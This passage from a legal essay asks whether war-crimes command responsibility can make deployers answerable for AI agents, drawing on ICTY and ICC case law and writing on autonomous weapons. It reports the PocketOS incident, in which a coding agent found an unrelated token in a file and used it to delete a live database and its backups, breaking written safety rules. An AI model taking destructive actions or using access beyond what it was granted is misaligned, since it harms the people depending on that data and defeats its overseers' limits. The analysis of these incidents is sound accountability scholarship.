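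The trial judges accepted that more shelling was a real and obvious risk. But they found that Strugar lacked the required knowledge until the attack was under way, because before then there had been no "substantial likelihood" that his forces would shell the Old Town. They also doubted that he would have learned more by investigating further.

In 2008 the appeal judges held that this set the threshold too high. The information must alert the superior to a risk and justify further inquiry, but the risk need not be strong (paragraph 304). On that test, Strugar was on notice from midnight, before the attack began. The information he had justified asking whether his subordinates understood the order to attack Srđ and were inclined to obey the ban on shelling the Old Town (paragraph 307).

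This makes inquiry broader than looking into past crimes. Strugar already knew about the events of October and November, but he had not checked whether his safeguards were working, even though they had failed twice.

The judges' phrase "sufficiently alarming" is vague and rather circular, since information is alarming enough if it justifies inquiry, and vice versa. They did not attach a probability to the phrase, and it's hard to see how they could have. The outcomes are more informative. Strugar and Kubura had both left an earlier crime of the same kind unpunished, but only Strugar had reason to know before the next one started. His troops had attacked the same target only weeks earlier, and he was sending them back towards it.

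### Knowing of a crime but not of the subordinate's part in it

Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in and around Srebrenica. *ICTY Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case of Naser Orić* (eitand, 2008) reports that the trial judges convicted him in 2006 of failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees. The crimes took place at the police station and in another building in the town between December 1992 and March 1993. The appeal judges acquitted him in July 2008. According to the International Law Observer, they had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place in both buildings, but held that this was not enough to convict an individual.

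The trial judges examined what Orić knew about the crimes against the detainees, but made no finding on whether he knew, or had reason to know, of any criminal conduct by his own subordinate, the military police commander Atif Krdžić. The appeal judges treated knowledge of the crimes and knowledge of Krdžić's conduct as separate facts, although a court can sometimes infer the second from the first. They asked prosecutors whether any other evidence could support the missing finding, and prosecutors could not identify any.

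The acquittal fits command responsibility, which punishes a superior for failing to control his own people. A commander who learns that prisoners are dying in his town has an obvious reason to ask who is killing them. But if he has no reason to connect his own people with the killings, he cannot tell from the deaths that he has failed to control them.

### What made information count

Six considerations recur in these decisions: where the information came from, how specific it was, how similar the known conduct was to the later crime, how serious the danger was, when the information arrived, and whether the accused received it. No tribunal drew up a checklist of them.

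The source of the information mattered most in another part of Hadžihasanović's case. Soldiers of the 7th Brigade were mistreating detainees in the basement of a music school in Zenica. The trial judges held that rumours in the town about the school were not enough to put him on notice. But he had also heard allegations from European monitors, from Bosnian Croat forces and from a judge, Vlado Adamović. Hadžihasanović replied that the brigade had hidden the detainees from him and that two of his senior officers had visited the school and seen none. The ICTY appeal judges thought the concealment was irrelevant because the warnings had come from outside the brigade (paragraph 173). He had asked the brigade's own security officer to investigate, but the trial judges held that he could not be satisfied with that investigation alone.

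The information could be general, but it had to concern the accused's own subordinates. Krnojelac's lawyers argued that if general information were enough, anyone running a prison in an ethnic war would be on notice of every possible crime there. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges addressed this concern in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a local mayor. The IRMCT extracts show that they distinguished information about the general situation at the time from general information that his subordinates might commit crimes, and only the second kind counts as notice.

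A superior also did not need to know every detail. Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM, argued that he could be responsible for its journalists' incitement only if he had direct personal knowledge of what they were saying. The appeal judges disagreed. Nobody had denounced the broadcasts as crimes at the time, and the Ministry of Information had not called them criminal, but the judges considered this irrelevant to whether he was on notice.

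Judges assessed similarity in both law and fact. In Krnojelac they compared the legal elements of beating and torture, while in Kubura they compared the places, dates and frequency of looting. Factual similarity seems to have mattered more in practice, because it shows that the same people are likely to do the same thing again.

It is less settled how much the seriousness of the possible harm matters. The trial judges in Strugar thought a cautious commander might well have issued a new order protecting the Old Town, because more illegal shelling could have had such serious consequences. They did not think this made Strugar liable, but the ICTY appeal judges cited the remark when explaining why he should have inquired. This suggests that a smaller risk is enough to put a commander on notice when the possible harm is grave, though the judges did not state that as a rule.

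A commander's duty depends on when he receives the information. If he first hears of a crime after it has ended, he cannot have failed to prevent it, but he has a duty to punish it. If he hears while it is going on, as Kubura did, he has to stop it as well. Article 86(2) refers to "the circumstances at the time", so a court cannot use later information to make an early warning look clearer than it was.

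Prosecutors had to show that the information was available to the commander, but not that he had read it. The hardest thing to prove was often that he had received it. One army report described the looting in Vareš while it was happening, but the trial judges could not confirm that Kubura had received it, so they did not treat it as proof of his knowledge. They did infer that he had received an order from his own corps to prevent looting, because the 7th Brigade was the corps' only brigade in the town that day (paragraph 264).

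## Did a commander have to go looking for information?

Krnojelac, Strugar and Kubura had all received some information about their subordinates' crimes, and the judges had to decide whether it was enough. Another commander may have received none because he never arranged for anyone to tell him. Whether the law should excuse him is the main disagreement among judges and scholars about command responsibility. The question matters for AI agents because a deployer that has never tested its agent is in a similar position.

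### Ignorance through neglect

Tihomir Blaškić commanded the HVO, the Bosnian Croat army, in central Bosnia. In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2000) convicted him on nineteen counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. The judges found that he had ordered the crimes and that, in any event, he had failed as a commander to prevent or punish them. The second finding required them to interpret the words "had reason to know".

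Blaškić's lawyers argued that a commander "had reason to know" only if he wantonly disregarded information he had that could lead to just one conclusion. Prosecutors argued that the phrase also covered a commander with no information, if his ignorance came from a serious failure to obtain what he could reasonably have found out.

The trial judges found that the trials after the Second World War supported the prosecutors' position. The Tokyo tribunal, which tried Japan's wartime leaders, held that those responsible for prisoners must set up a system to protect them and check that it works. Officials with this responsibility were liable for crimes they did not know about if they were "at fault in having failed to acquire such knowledge". They could not always rely on assurances from the people who ran the camps, because frequent reports of crimes might give them reason to doubt those assurances.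 The trial judges also cited the Roechling court, which had held that the head of a steel firm had a duty to stay informed.

These precedents are weaker than they seem, because the defendants often had plenty of warning. Judges also told Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who ran businesses that used concentration camp labour, that he had a duty to know, but inmates in obviously poor physical condition walked past his office every day.

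The trial judges' most recent example came from an Israeli commission of inquiry into the 1982 massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. No expert had warned Israel's chief of staff about letting Phalangist militiamen into the camps. The commission held that he should have foreseen the danger anyway, from common knowledge and the special information he had. The commission was not a criminal court, though, and the chief of staff knew how much the militiamen hated Palestinians.

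The judges concluded that a commander who has been diligent is not to blame for what he does not know, but that ignorance is no defence if it results from "negligence in the discharge of his duties" (paragraph 332). This phrase is looser than those in their sources. One of the Nuremberg tribunals had required "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing, and the judges had summed up the post-war standard as "criminal dereliction" ten paragraphs earlier.

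The following year, the Čelebići appeal judges rejected a similar argument from prosecutors. They accepted that failing to set up a reporting system might be a matter for military discipline, but feared that basing command responsibility on it would come close to strict liability. In Blaškić's appeal, his lawyers argued that international law has no crime of "negligent murder". Prosecutors conceded that "had reason to know" did not include "should have known", but maintained that the trial judges' mistake made no difference because none of their findings rested solely on a breach of a duty to know. Blaškić's lawyers replied that the concession alone was grounds to overturn his conviction.

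In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* (2004), the appeal judges held that Čelebići had settled the question. A superior is liable only if information was available to him that would have put him on notice. Neglecting a duty to acquire such information is not an offence under the tribunal's Statute (paragraph 62). The judges also endorsed a warning from the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges in Bagilishema that references to negligence "are likely to lead to confusion of thought" (paragraph 63).

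The IRMCT extracts from Bagilishema give the reasons for that warning. The judges thought it was unfair to convict someone on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined, and that military discipline could deal with some breaches of duty. They admitted that it was difficult to say in the abstract which breaches were criminal, and they did not try. But they said that a superior may be responsible for "culpably or wilfully disregarding" his duties, and "culpably" does not obviously exclude serious carelessness.

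Under the ICTY's rule, a commander did not have to go looking for information until something had alerted him. Wilful blindness may be an exception. Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, points to a line in the Blaškić appeal judgment suggesting that a commander is liable if he deliberately refrains from finding out. But Robinson thinks that suggestion is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the commander already have alarming information.

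### The two standards in the Rome Statute

States negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998, before either appeal judgment, and they chose different words. Under Article 28(a), a military commander, or someone effectively acting as one, is criminally responsible if he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Under Article 28(b), all other superiors must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that their subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes. Those crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

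The standard for other superiors is more lenient than both the ICTY's and the one for commanders. At the ICTY, general information that called for further inquiry was enough, even if the superior had never read it. Under Article 28(b), the information must clearly indicate the crimes, and the superior must have consciously disregarded it. A superior probably could not consciously disregard a report without at least suspecting what was in it.

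The International Criminal Court (2009) explained "should have known" when deciding whether there was enough evidence to try Jean-Pierre Bemba, the Congolese leader whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. In this confirmation decision, the judges treated him as a military-type commander and described "should have known" as "a form of negligence" (paragraph 429). The standard requires a commander to take active steps to find out what his troops are doing and to inquire, "regardless of the availability of information at the time" about the crime (paragraph 433). The judges added that the drafters had meant to be stricter with commanders than with other superiors.

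The judges were more cautious in the next paragraph, where they wrote that a commander may be considered to have known if he had general information that put him on notice and justified further inquiry. This is essentially the ICTY's test, and it describes a commander who already has a warning. The judges came closest to saying what a commander without a warning must do when they listed ways of preventing crimes, including obtaining reports that operations complied with international law (paragraph 438).

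They also made the embarrassing mistake of quoting the Blaškić trial judges' conclusion on negligence to define "should have known" without mentioning that the ICTY appeal judges had rejected it five years earlier. In International Justice Monitor's *The Doctrine of "Command Responsibility" in the Bemba Case*, the lawyer Jacques Mbokani calls this hard to forgive and argues that it casts suspicion on the whole analysis of Bemba's knowledge. The error probably damages the legal standard less than Mbokani suggests, because the appeal judges rejected the passage as a reading of "had reason to know", and the Rome Statute uses "should have known" instead. Mbokani's stronger point is that a commander has a duty to try to find information, which the 2009 decision at times seems to treat as a duty to succeed.

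Bemba's trial did not settle what "should have known" means, because the judges convicted him in 2016 based on actual knowledge. According to the International Criminal Court's transcript of the appeal hearing (2018), they found it "unnecessary" to use the lower standard. They had given notice that they might rely on Regulation 55, which lets judges change the legal characterisation of the facts, but they never did. One speaker at the hearing argued that it would be unfair to introduce "should have known" on appeal, almost ten years after the confirmation decision.

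The appeal judges then acquitted Bemba on other grounds. An opinion in the case from the International Criminal Court (2018) calls the two standards "fundamentally different" and concludes that the findings on Bemba's knowledge lacked sufficient evidence. If that is right, his guilt could have depended on which standard the court applied.

### A careless commander and an intentional crime

The simplest argument for "should have known" is that a commander shouldn't benefit from failing to set up a reporting system. An ICC Forum contributor quotes the law professor Roger Clark, who called a requirement of actual knowledge "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil". The ICTY's rule reduces this problem because it covers reports that the commander never read, but it doesn't help if there are no reports.

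Robinson imagines a commander who tells her staff at the outset never to report crimes by her own forces. They obey, so she hears nothing and would be acquitted under the ICTY's usual test. Robinson compares her to a pilot who has a duty to turn on a system of warning lights and a duty to respond to them. The ICTY's rule covers only the second duty, so a pilot who never turned the system on would be acquitted. The rule can also be too harsh, because it treats a commander as having the information in a report on her desk even if urgent work gave her no reasonable chance to read it.

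The 2009 Bemba decision makes the first of these problems worse. The judges accepted that an organisation's established reporting and monitoring systems can help prove its commander's actual knowledge (paragraph 431). If carelessness were never enough for liability, a commander who set up good reporting would be easier to convict than one who set up none.

The main objection, made by the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, whom Robinson quotes, is that command responsibility turns a negligent omission into an intentional crime of the gravest kind. A superior who may not even have condoned the crimes is "stigmatized in the same way" as those who meant to commit them. Guénaël Mettraux finds it "plainly unfair" to turn a commander into a murderer or a rapist because he failed to stay informed. The objection is strongest for genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group, because a commander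 who never found out what his soldiers were doing may not have had that intent. Meloni (2007) sees a related difficulty in sentencing a superior for his subordinates' intentional crimes when he negligently failed to know of them.

Few of these critics think a grossly careless commander should go unpunished. Robinson reports that most scholars in the field accept criminal negligence as a basis for some offences, such as a separate crime of neglecting one's duty as a commander. They disagree about whether that neglect should make him a party to the murders.

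Robinson's first reply is that failing in a duty to stay informed can be seriously blameworthy in itself. Criminal negligence requires both a gross departure from reasonable care and conduct that poses an obvious risk to others. Robinson uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a man who drives while gazing into his girlfriend's eyes. "I just didn't think" is a poor excuse for him because driving required him to think. Failing to notice something can show how little a person cares about it, so a court should ask why the commander did not know.

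Robinson reads "should have known" as requiring only a reasonable effort to find out. A commander is liable only if he seriously neglected to inquire, had the means to find out, and would have found out had he tried. Someone who had just taken over a disorganised force and had no realistic chance to set up reporting would not be guilty. In his view, the ICTY judges were rejecting a duty to know about every crime, which nobody had proposed. Such a duty would indeed be strict liability, since a commander would be guilty whether he knew or not.

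Robinson's second reply is that Damaška and Mettraux judge the commander as if the law labelled him a murderer. Robinson regards command responsibility as a form of accessory liability, which applies to people who contribute to someone else's crime and does not require them to share the perpetrator's intent. The Rwanda tribunal, for example, held that an accomplice to genocide need not intend to destroy the group. A conviction would therefore mean that the commander culpably made the crimes easier to commit, which is true.

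This answers the point about intent better than the point about knowledge. Ordinary aiders need not share the purpose of the crime, but they must know that they are helping, as the ICTY appeal judges said in Blaškić's own case (paragraph 49). A commander who never found out about the crime lacks that knowledge. Robinson accepts that command responsibility goes further than ordinary aiding, and justifies this by the danger that armed forces pose to civilians. A commander who does not bother to monitor her troops may show more contempt for civilians than one who monitors them, learns of a risk and hopes that nothing will happen.

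That argument is persuasive when a commander forbids reports or never asks for any. It is less persuasive when a commander set up a mediocre system that missed something, and much then depends on how bad the neglect has to be. Robinson reads Article 28(a) as requiring criminal negligence, but its text does not expressly require the failure to be gross. The 2009 judges wrote of a superior who has "merely been negligent in failing to acquire knowledge", a phrase they took from a submission by Amnesty International. If ordinary negligence were enough, Damaška's objection would be hard to answer.

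### Which standard applies to a company's managers?

Most company managers would fall under Article 28(b), which the 2009 decision applies to civilians who hold authority either formally or only in practice (paragraph 406). A director who personally ran a company's armed guards might face the stricter standard for military commanders, because people who "effectively act" as military commanders include those who control irregular forces through a chain of command. But a tea factory director like Musema would presumably be an ordinary civilian superior. The Rome Statute therefore requires less of a business leader than the Roechling court did in 1949.

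Article 28 concerns genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it can serve only as a model for a case such as a marketplace whose AI agent pays out wrongful refunds. Its two standards can lead to opposite results if the marketplace's managers never tested the agent or checked its payments, and no complaint reached them. Under the commander's standard, that neglect could itself make them responsible if a reasonable check would have revealed the problem. Under the standard for other superiors, they would be responsible only if they had consciously disregarded information that clearly showed what the agent was doing, and they had no such information.

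The reasons for treating commanders more strictly could also apply to people who aren't soldiers. The drafters pointed to the kind of responsibility commanders have, and Robinson points to the danger of what they supervise. A company whose agent summarises meetings has little in common with a commander in either respect. The comparison is closer if the agent can spend other people's money or break into their computers, which makes a duty to look for its failures easier to defend.

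## Is a deployer's control over an AI agent like a commander's control over troops?

Unlike a commander, a deployer controls software, not people. Lawyers have argued about whether that difference rules out command responsibility, mostly for autonomous weapons, which can operate without a person directing each step. Their arguments concern war crimes but cover most of the objections to treating a deployer like a commander.

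### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose is guilty in the same way as one who uses a rifle. Guilt is harder to establish when a commander launches the weapon at a lawful target and then learns that it attacked civilians, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this commander may have had neither.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, try to fill this gap by treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Soldiers make their own decisions within a system of orders, supervision and correction. An autonomous cyber weapon selects and attacks targets on computer networks, and it also operates within such a system. The commander controls it by technical means, and can limit its targets and running time, monitor it and withdraw it. In their view, a commander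 whose powers amount to effective control can be responsible for what the weapon does.

A commander who can watch a cyber weapon in real time and abort its attack has effective control over it. Control is more doubtful with a weapon like Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility's network had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet could not communicate with its operators once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander has no effective control over a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. They distinguish such a weapon from one that carries out an order in an unexpected way because it processes information differently from its commander.

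It is hard to distinguish a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way from one that has gone rogue. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to disable a radar station, and it does so by cutting off power to the whole district, including a hospital. This achieves the commander's goal by a method he would have forbidden. A court could decide that the weapon carried out the order, in which case the commander might be liable, or that it went rogue, and acquit him.

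Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that command responsibility concerns a relationship between people. Commanders can withdraw or restrict any weapon in their arsenal, but no one considers a missile a subordinate. Several signs of effective control that courts look for, such as the power to promote or discipline, make sense only for human beings. Military training also relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, which weapons lack.

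Spadaro also argues that a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and that a machine cannot form criminal intent. Buchan and Tsagourias had argued that the physical part of the crime is enough. They relied on Meloni's view that a superior can be liable for failing to prevent a crime even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that excuses apply in exceptional cases, whereas a machine never has the necessary state of mind.

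Spadaro also argues, less convincingly, that a commander lacks the "material ability" that effective control requires, because he cannot discipline a weapon or send it to a prosecutor. But the ICTY defined effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can often prevent the harm. The argument about the missing crime doesn't have this problem. It probably rules out command responsibility under current criminal law, because a commander cannot be responsible for a crime that nobody committed.

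Spadaro rejects the idea that the weapon is a subordinate but keeps a rule that is more useful for deployers, that information about its failures creates a duty to act. When a weapon first malfunctions and kills civilians, its human operator may lack the intent for a war crime, in which case the operator's superior isn't liable either. After that, both are "on notice" about future uses. If the operator keeps using the faulty weapon with the state of mind that a war crime requires, the superior can be liable for failing to prevent the crime. The superior might even have to take the weapon out of service until someone has reprogrammed it.

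### Adapting the doctrine

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility to AI. They focus on Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel's military has used to recommend targets in Gaza. A human approves each strike, but Scharf and Bazzy think this oversight is often superficial, because the systems are fast and opaque and people tend to trust their output. According to reports they cite, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants and had an error rate of up to ten percent.

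Scharf and Bazzy propose that commanders treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate". The duty to train subordinates becomes a duty to test the system and correct its errors, and the duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Discipline falls on the people responsible for the system, because the system has no agency or intent. They would apply the "should have known" standard to commanders, and would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each has authority over part of the system.

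The proposal usefully gives commanders a reason to find out what their systems do, but it doesn't explain who committed the underlying crime. If the system has no intent and the human analyst made an honest mistake, neither has committed the crime, and calling the system a subordinate doesn't change that. The broad definition of a commander is also hard to reconcile with the ICTY's decisions. A procurement officer may influence which targets the military attacks without being able to stop a strike, and Delalić's acquittal shows that influence is not enough. Buchan and Tsagourias are much more cautious. They would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, and would exclude manufacturers and developers altogether.

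Scharf and Bazzy propose instead to treat people who knowingly deploy a risky system as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 of contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro. Their approach avoids calling the system a subordinate, but Katanga helped a group of people who shared a criminal purpose, and an AI system that misidentifies a target shares no such purpose with anyone. They would also extend liability from risks the person knew about to "reasonably foreseeable" ones, which is a large step for a form of liability based on knowing contribution.

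Bo (2025) warns in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that courts may blame the wrong person. Programmers, data labellers, analysts and commanders all shape what a targeting system does, and their mistakes compound. Bo points to research on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but investigators and the public still held the pilot responsible. Courts could make the same mistake with deployers, because the organisation using the agent when it failed is the easiest to identify but may have had little power over what went wrong.

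Other writers use command responsibility to define "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates on regulating autonomous weapons that has no agreed meaning. One is Matthew Miller, whose work is cited by Spadaro and by Scharf and Bazzy. On his approach, commanders can do their duty only if they understand the technology well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully, and have a way to monitor and stop it. Spadaro accepts much of this as a description of what superiors should do. The approach works better as a standard for designing and buying weapons than as a rule of liability, since it doesn't determine who should answer for a weapon that nobody could control. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest a partial answer, which is that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon he has not tested or cannot control.

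Spadaro's argument is the more convincing one about criminal convictions. But the proposal to apply ideas from command responsibility to deployers is more modest. It requires only that an organisation had the power to prevent a harm and had information that should have led it to use that power. The agent does not have to be a subordinate in any legal sense.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Even as a loose model, command responsibility assumes things about soldiers that are not true of AI agents.

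An agent commits no crime of its own, but this matters much less in civil law. The sellers on the online marketplace have lost money that the marketplace had no right to take, and they don't have to prove that the refund agent is a criminal. A rule for deployers could therefore start from the harm. It should not depend on whether a person would have committed a crime by doing the same thing, since many of the worst failures would be innocent mistakes if an employee made them. California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so the absence of a guilty agent doesn't give deployers there a ready excuse.

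An agent also cannot be deterred or punished. Impunity can encourage soldiers to commit more crimes, but an agent doesn't learn from what happened to another agent. Spadaro thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves none of the usual aims of punishment. That is right about retribution and deterrence, but it overlooks incapacitation, since a weapon that is switched off can't attack anyone. Buchan and Tsagourias note that the Rome Statute includes a duty to "repress" crimes, which the trial judges in Bemba's case took to include restraining them. On that reading, a commander can respond to a weapon's failure by having it patched, sending it back to the programmers or withdrawing it.

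Deployers can similarly withdraw the agent, reduce its permissions or report the failure to the developer. Reporting is the weakest option. The ICTY sometimes accepted a report to the competent authorities as adequate, but those authorities had the power and the duty to investigate. A developer is a supplier with its own commercial interests, and it may take months to fix the fault or decide not to fix it. A deployer that reports that an agent is issuing wrongful refunds but leaves it connected to the payment system has not done enough, because the deployer could have disconnected it.

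Finally, a deployer can run many copies of the same agent. A company that runs two hundred copies with the same instructions and permissions should expect them all to share a fault that it finds in one, whereas a commander who learns that one soldier is violent has learned little about the others. Withdrawing only the copy that failed would leave the fault in the rest, so the deployer has to restrict every copy that could fail in the same way.

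Updates complicate the comparison, because a new version of the model may remove a fault or introduce one in an agent that had worked well for a year. Buchan and Tsagourias would expect a commander to install available software that makes a weapon better at telling civilian networks from military ones, and to limit automatic updates that might make it less lawful. The equivalent for a deployer is to record which version it is running and test the agent again when that changes. Commanders have faced a similar problem when new recruits replaced experienced soldiers, but a supplier can change the model behind all of a deployer's agents at once.

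### What a deployer can change

The online marketplace has a good deal of material ability to prevent wrongful refunds, and it can use that ability without understanding how the model works. It chooses the agent's task and decides whether the agent can issue refunds or only recommend them. It can cap each refund, require an employee to approve large ones, log every payment, and revoke the agent's access to the payment system.

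The marketplace usually cannot retrain the model or change the developer's built-in safeguards. If the agent tends to skip the check on returns, only the developer can remove that tendency. The marketplace can still stop it from costing the sellers money, which is often enough for prevention.

Some of these powers are more reliable than others. A payment system that rejects refunds without a return receipt works even if the agent doesn't follow an instruction such as "never refund a buyer before the goods arrive". An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and agents can act too fast for that. Buchan and Tsagourias make the same point about cyber weapons, which may strike before a commander can read the warning. A deployer therefore controls an agent mostly through decisions it makes before the agent starts work. If it gives an agent broad powers and no supervision,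 it should not be able to plead afterwards that it had no chance to intervene.

How much the deployer can change also depends on how it obtains the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and the deployer sends it requests over the internet. The developer can change or retire the model, and may be able to detect a pattern of failures across many customers that no single customer could see. The deployer can switch suppliers, or keep using one version for as long as the developer offers it.

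The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone can run a copy. The deployer can then freeze the version, train it further, log everything it does and remove its safeguards. The original developer can release a better version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. Most of the power to prevent harm has therefore passed to the deployer, but that power is material only if the deployer can use it. A small shop that downloads a model probably employs nobody who could retrain it, so, like a customer using a hosted model, it can realistically only restrict the agent or stop using it.

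Many agents are customised. A bank might take somebody else's model, write its own instructions, connect the model to its accounts and train it on past cases. The bank is then a developer as well as a deployer, and it cannot blame the model's original developer for a permission it added itself. If the bank hired a contractor for this work and only the contractor can change the settings, the bank may control little more than the contract and the off switch.

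Several organisations can therefore have control at once. Command responsibility allows for this, because effective control need not be exclusive. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that parallel commanders are each responsible according to the control they had at the time. In practice, it can be hard to work out who had which powers, as a failure at a small software company in April 2026 shows.

### The PocketOS deletion

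PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Cursor's coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

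According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used to test changes away from the live system. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, which works like a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

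When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession, which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and listed the safety rules it had broken. This text is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model's explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with what caused its behaviour. The command itself, which Railway confirms, is much better evidence.

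Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on most of the facts. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through the interface that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. It also kept separate disaster backups, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

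Several changes could have prevented the loss or made it less serious, and they were in different hands.

| Possible change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Keep the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS |
| Limit what the token could do | Railway, and PocketOS as far as Railway offered a choice |
| Require a person to approve destructive commands | Cursor, and PocketOS as far as Cursor's settings allowed |
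| Delay deletions so that customers can undo them | Railway |
| Keep a recent backup somewhere else | PocketOS |
| Train the model to avoid destructive shortcuts | Anthropic |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower powers. Crane writes that its tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens worked for only one project or environment, but admits that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token restricted to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to its live service, it may have needed one that worked in the live environment. Only a limit on the type of operation would then have stopped the deletion, and Abdelwahab lists such permissions only for outside applications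 that connect on a user's behalf.

Crane mostly blames the vendors. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) notes that he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. He has a good case against Railway, which changed its system within days. But PocketOS had material ability too. It could have stored the token elsewhere and kept a recent copy of its data with another company, and neither step required help from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

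PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, and they failed. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that real limits have to be in the systems the agent connects to. A commander's orders, by contrast, are among the best evidence of his control if his soldiers usually obey them. An agent may also follow its instructions nearly all the time, but a deployer that relies on them alone has no protection when the agent disobeys.

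The case also shows why the idea of a "rogue" agent is of little use. Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so one could say that it acted outside PocketOS's framework of command, or equally that it was carrying out its task by a terrible method. The steps PocketOS could have taken to prevent the deletion are the same either way.

### Agency law as an alternative

Some scholars think the law of agency is a better model than command responsibility. Kolt uses it to identify what can go wrong between an AI agent and its principal, the person it acts for. The agent may have information the principal lacks, it has discretion in how it carries out a task, and it may not be loyal to the principal's interests. Employees and brokers pose the same problems, but Kolt doubts the usual remedies will work as well for AI agents. Paying an AI agent a bonus achieves nothing, and the agent is difficult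 to monitor because it works at great speed and nobody can fully interpret its decisions.

A related rule makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The employer pays even if it chose its staff carefully and knew nothing about the wrong. If courts applied that rule to AI agents, the marketplace would have to compensate its sellers, and pleading ignorance would be no defense. Victims would benefit greatly because they wouldn't have to obtain the marketplace's internal records to prove what it knew.

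Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly, however. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong, so agency law runs into the same difficulty as command responsibility. To get round this, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. A court could then find that an agent had broken a legal duty without treating it as a person with rights. But the agent would have no money to pay damages, so the law would still have to decide which organisation is responsible for it.

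Courts would also have to decide when an agent was acting in the course of its work. Employers are often not liable for what an employee does on a private venture. An AI agent has no private life, but a deployer might argue that deleting a database was not part of the agent's assigned job. The Cursor agent's deletion would be a difficult case, because nobody had authorised it but the agent did it to complete an authorised task.

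An employer's liability for its employees determines who pays after harm occurs, but not what a manager should do when a warning arrives. Command responsibility adds a duty to prevent harm, which depends on what the superior knows. Under this model, a deployer that receives a warning must use the powers it has to prevent harm, and it is at fault if it does not. The model also distinguishes between deployers that liability without fault treats alike. A marketplace that ignored ten complaints about its agent has behaved much worse than one whose agent failed without warning, even if both owe their sellers the same amount.

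Under the command model, PocketOS's responsibility depends on what the company had been told before 24 April. Crane writes that PocketOS had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it otherwise. But he also quotes a warning in Railway's own documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he lists earlier reports of Cursor agents that destroyed files or ignored instructions to stop. He does not say whether he had seen those reports before the deletion. If PocketOS had no warning that called for further inquiry, the ICTY's test would excuse it, and the rental companies would have no claim on that basis for their losses that Saturday. They might have a claim if PocketOS were liable for its agent as an employer is for an employee. After the deletion, both PocketOS and Railway knew what an agent could do with a stray token, so neither could plausibly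 claim ignorance if it happened again.

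## What does the law already treat as a company's knowledge?

A car rental company that lost its bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would want compensation rather than a prosecution. Most claims against deployers will probably seek compensation too, so civil courts' rules on what a company knew will matter more in practice than any tribunal's. American courts have several such rules, some of them from criminal cases, and a claimant can often rely on more than one.

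### From employees to the company

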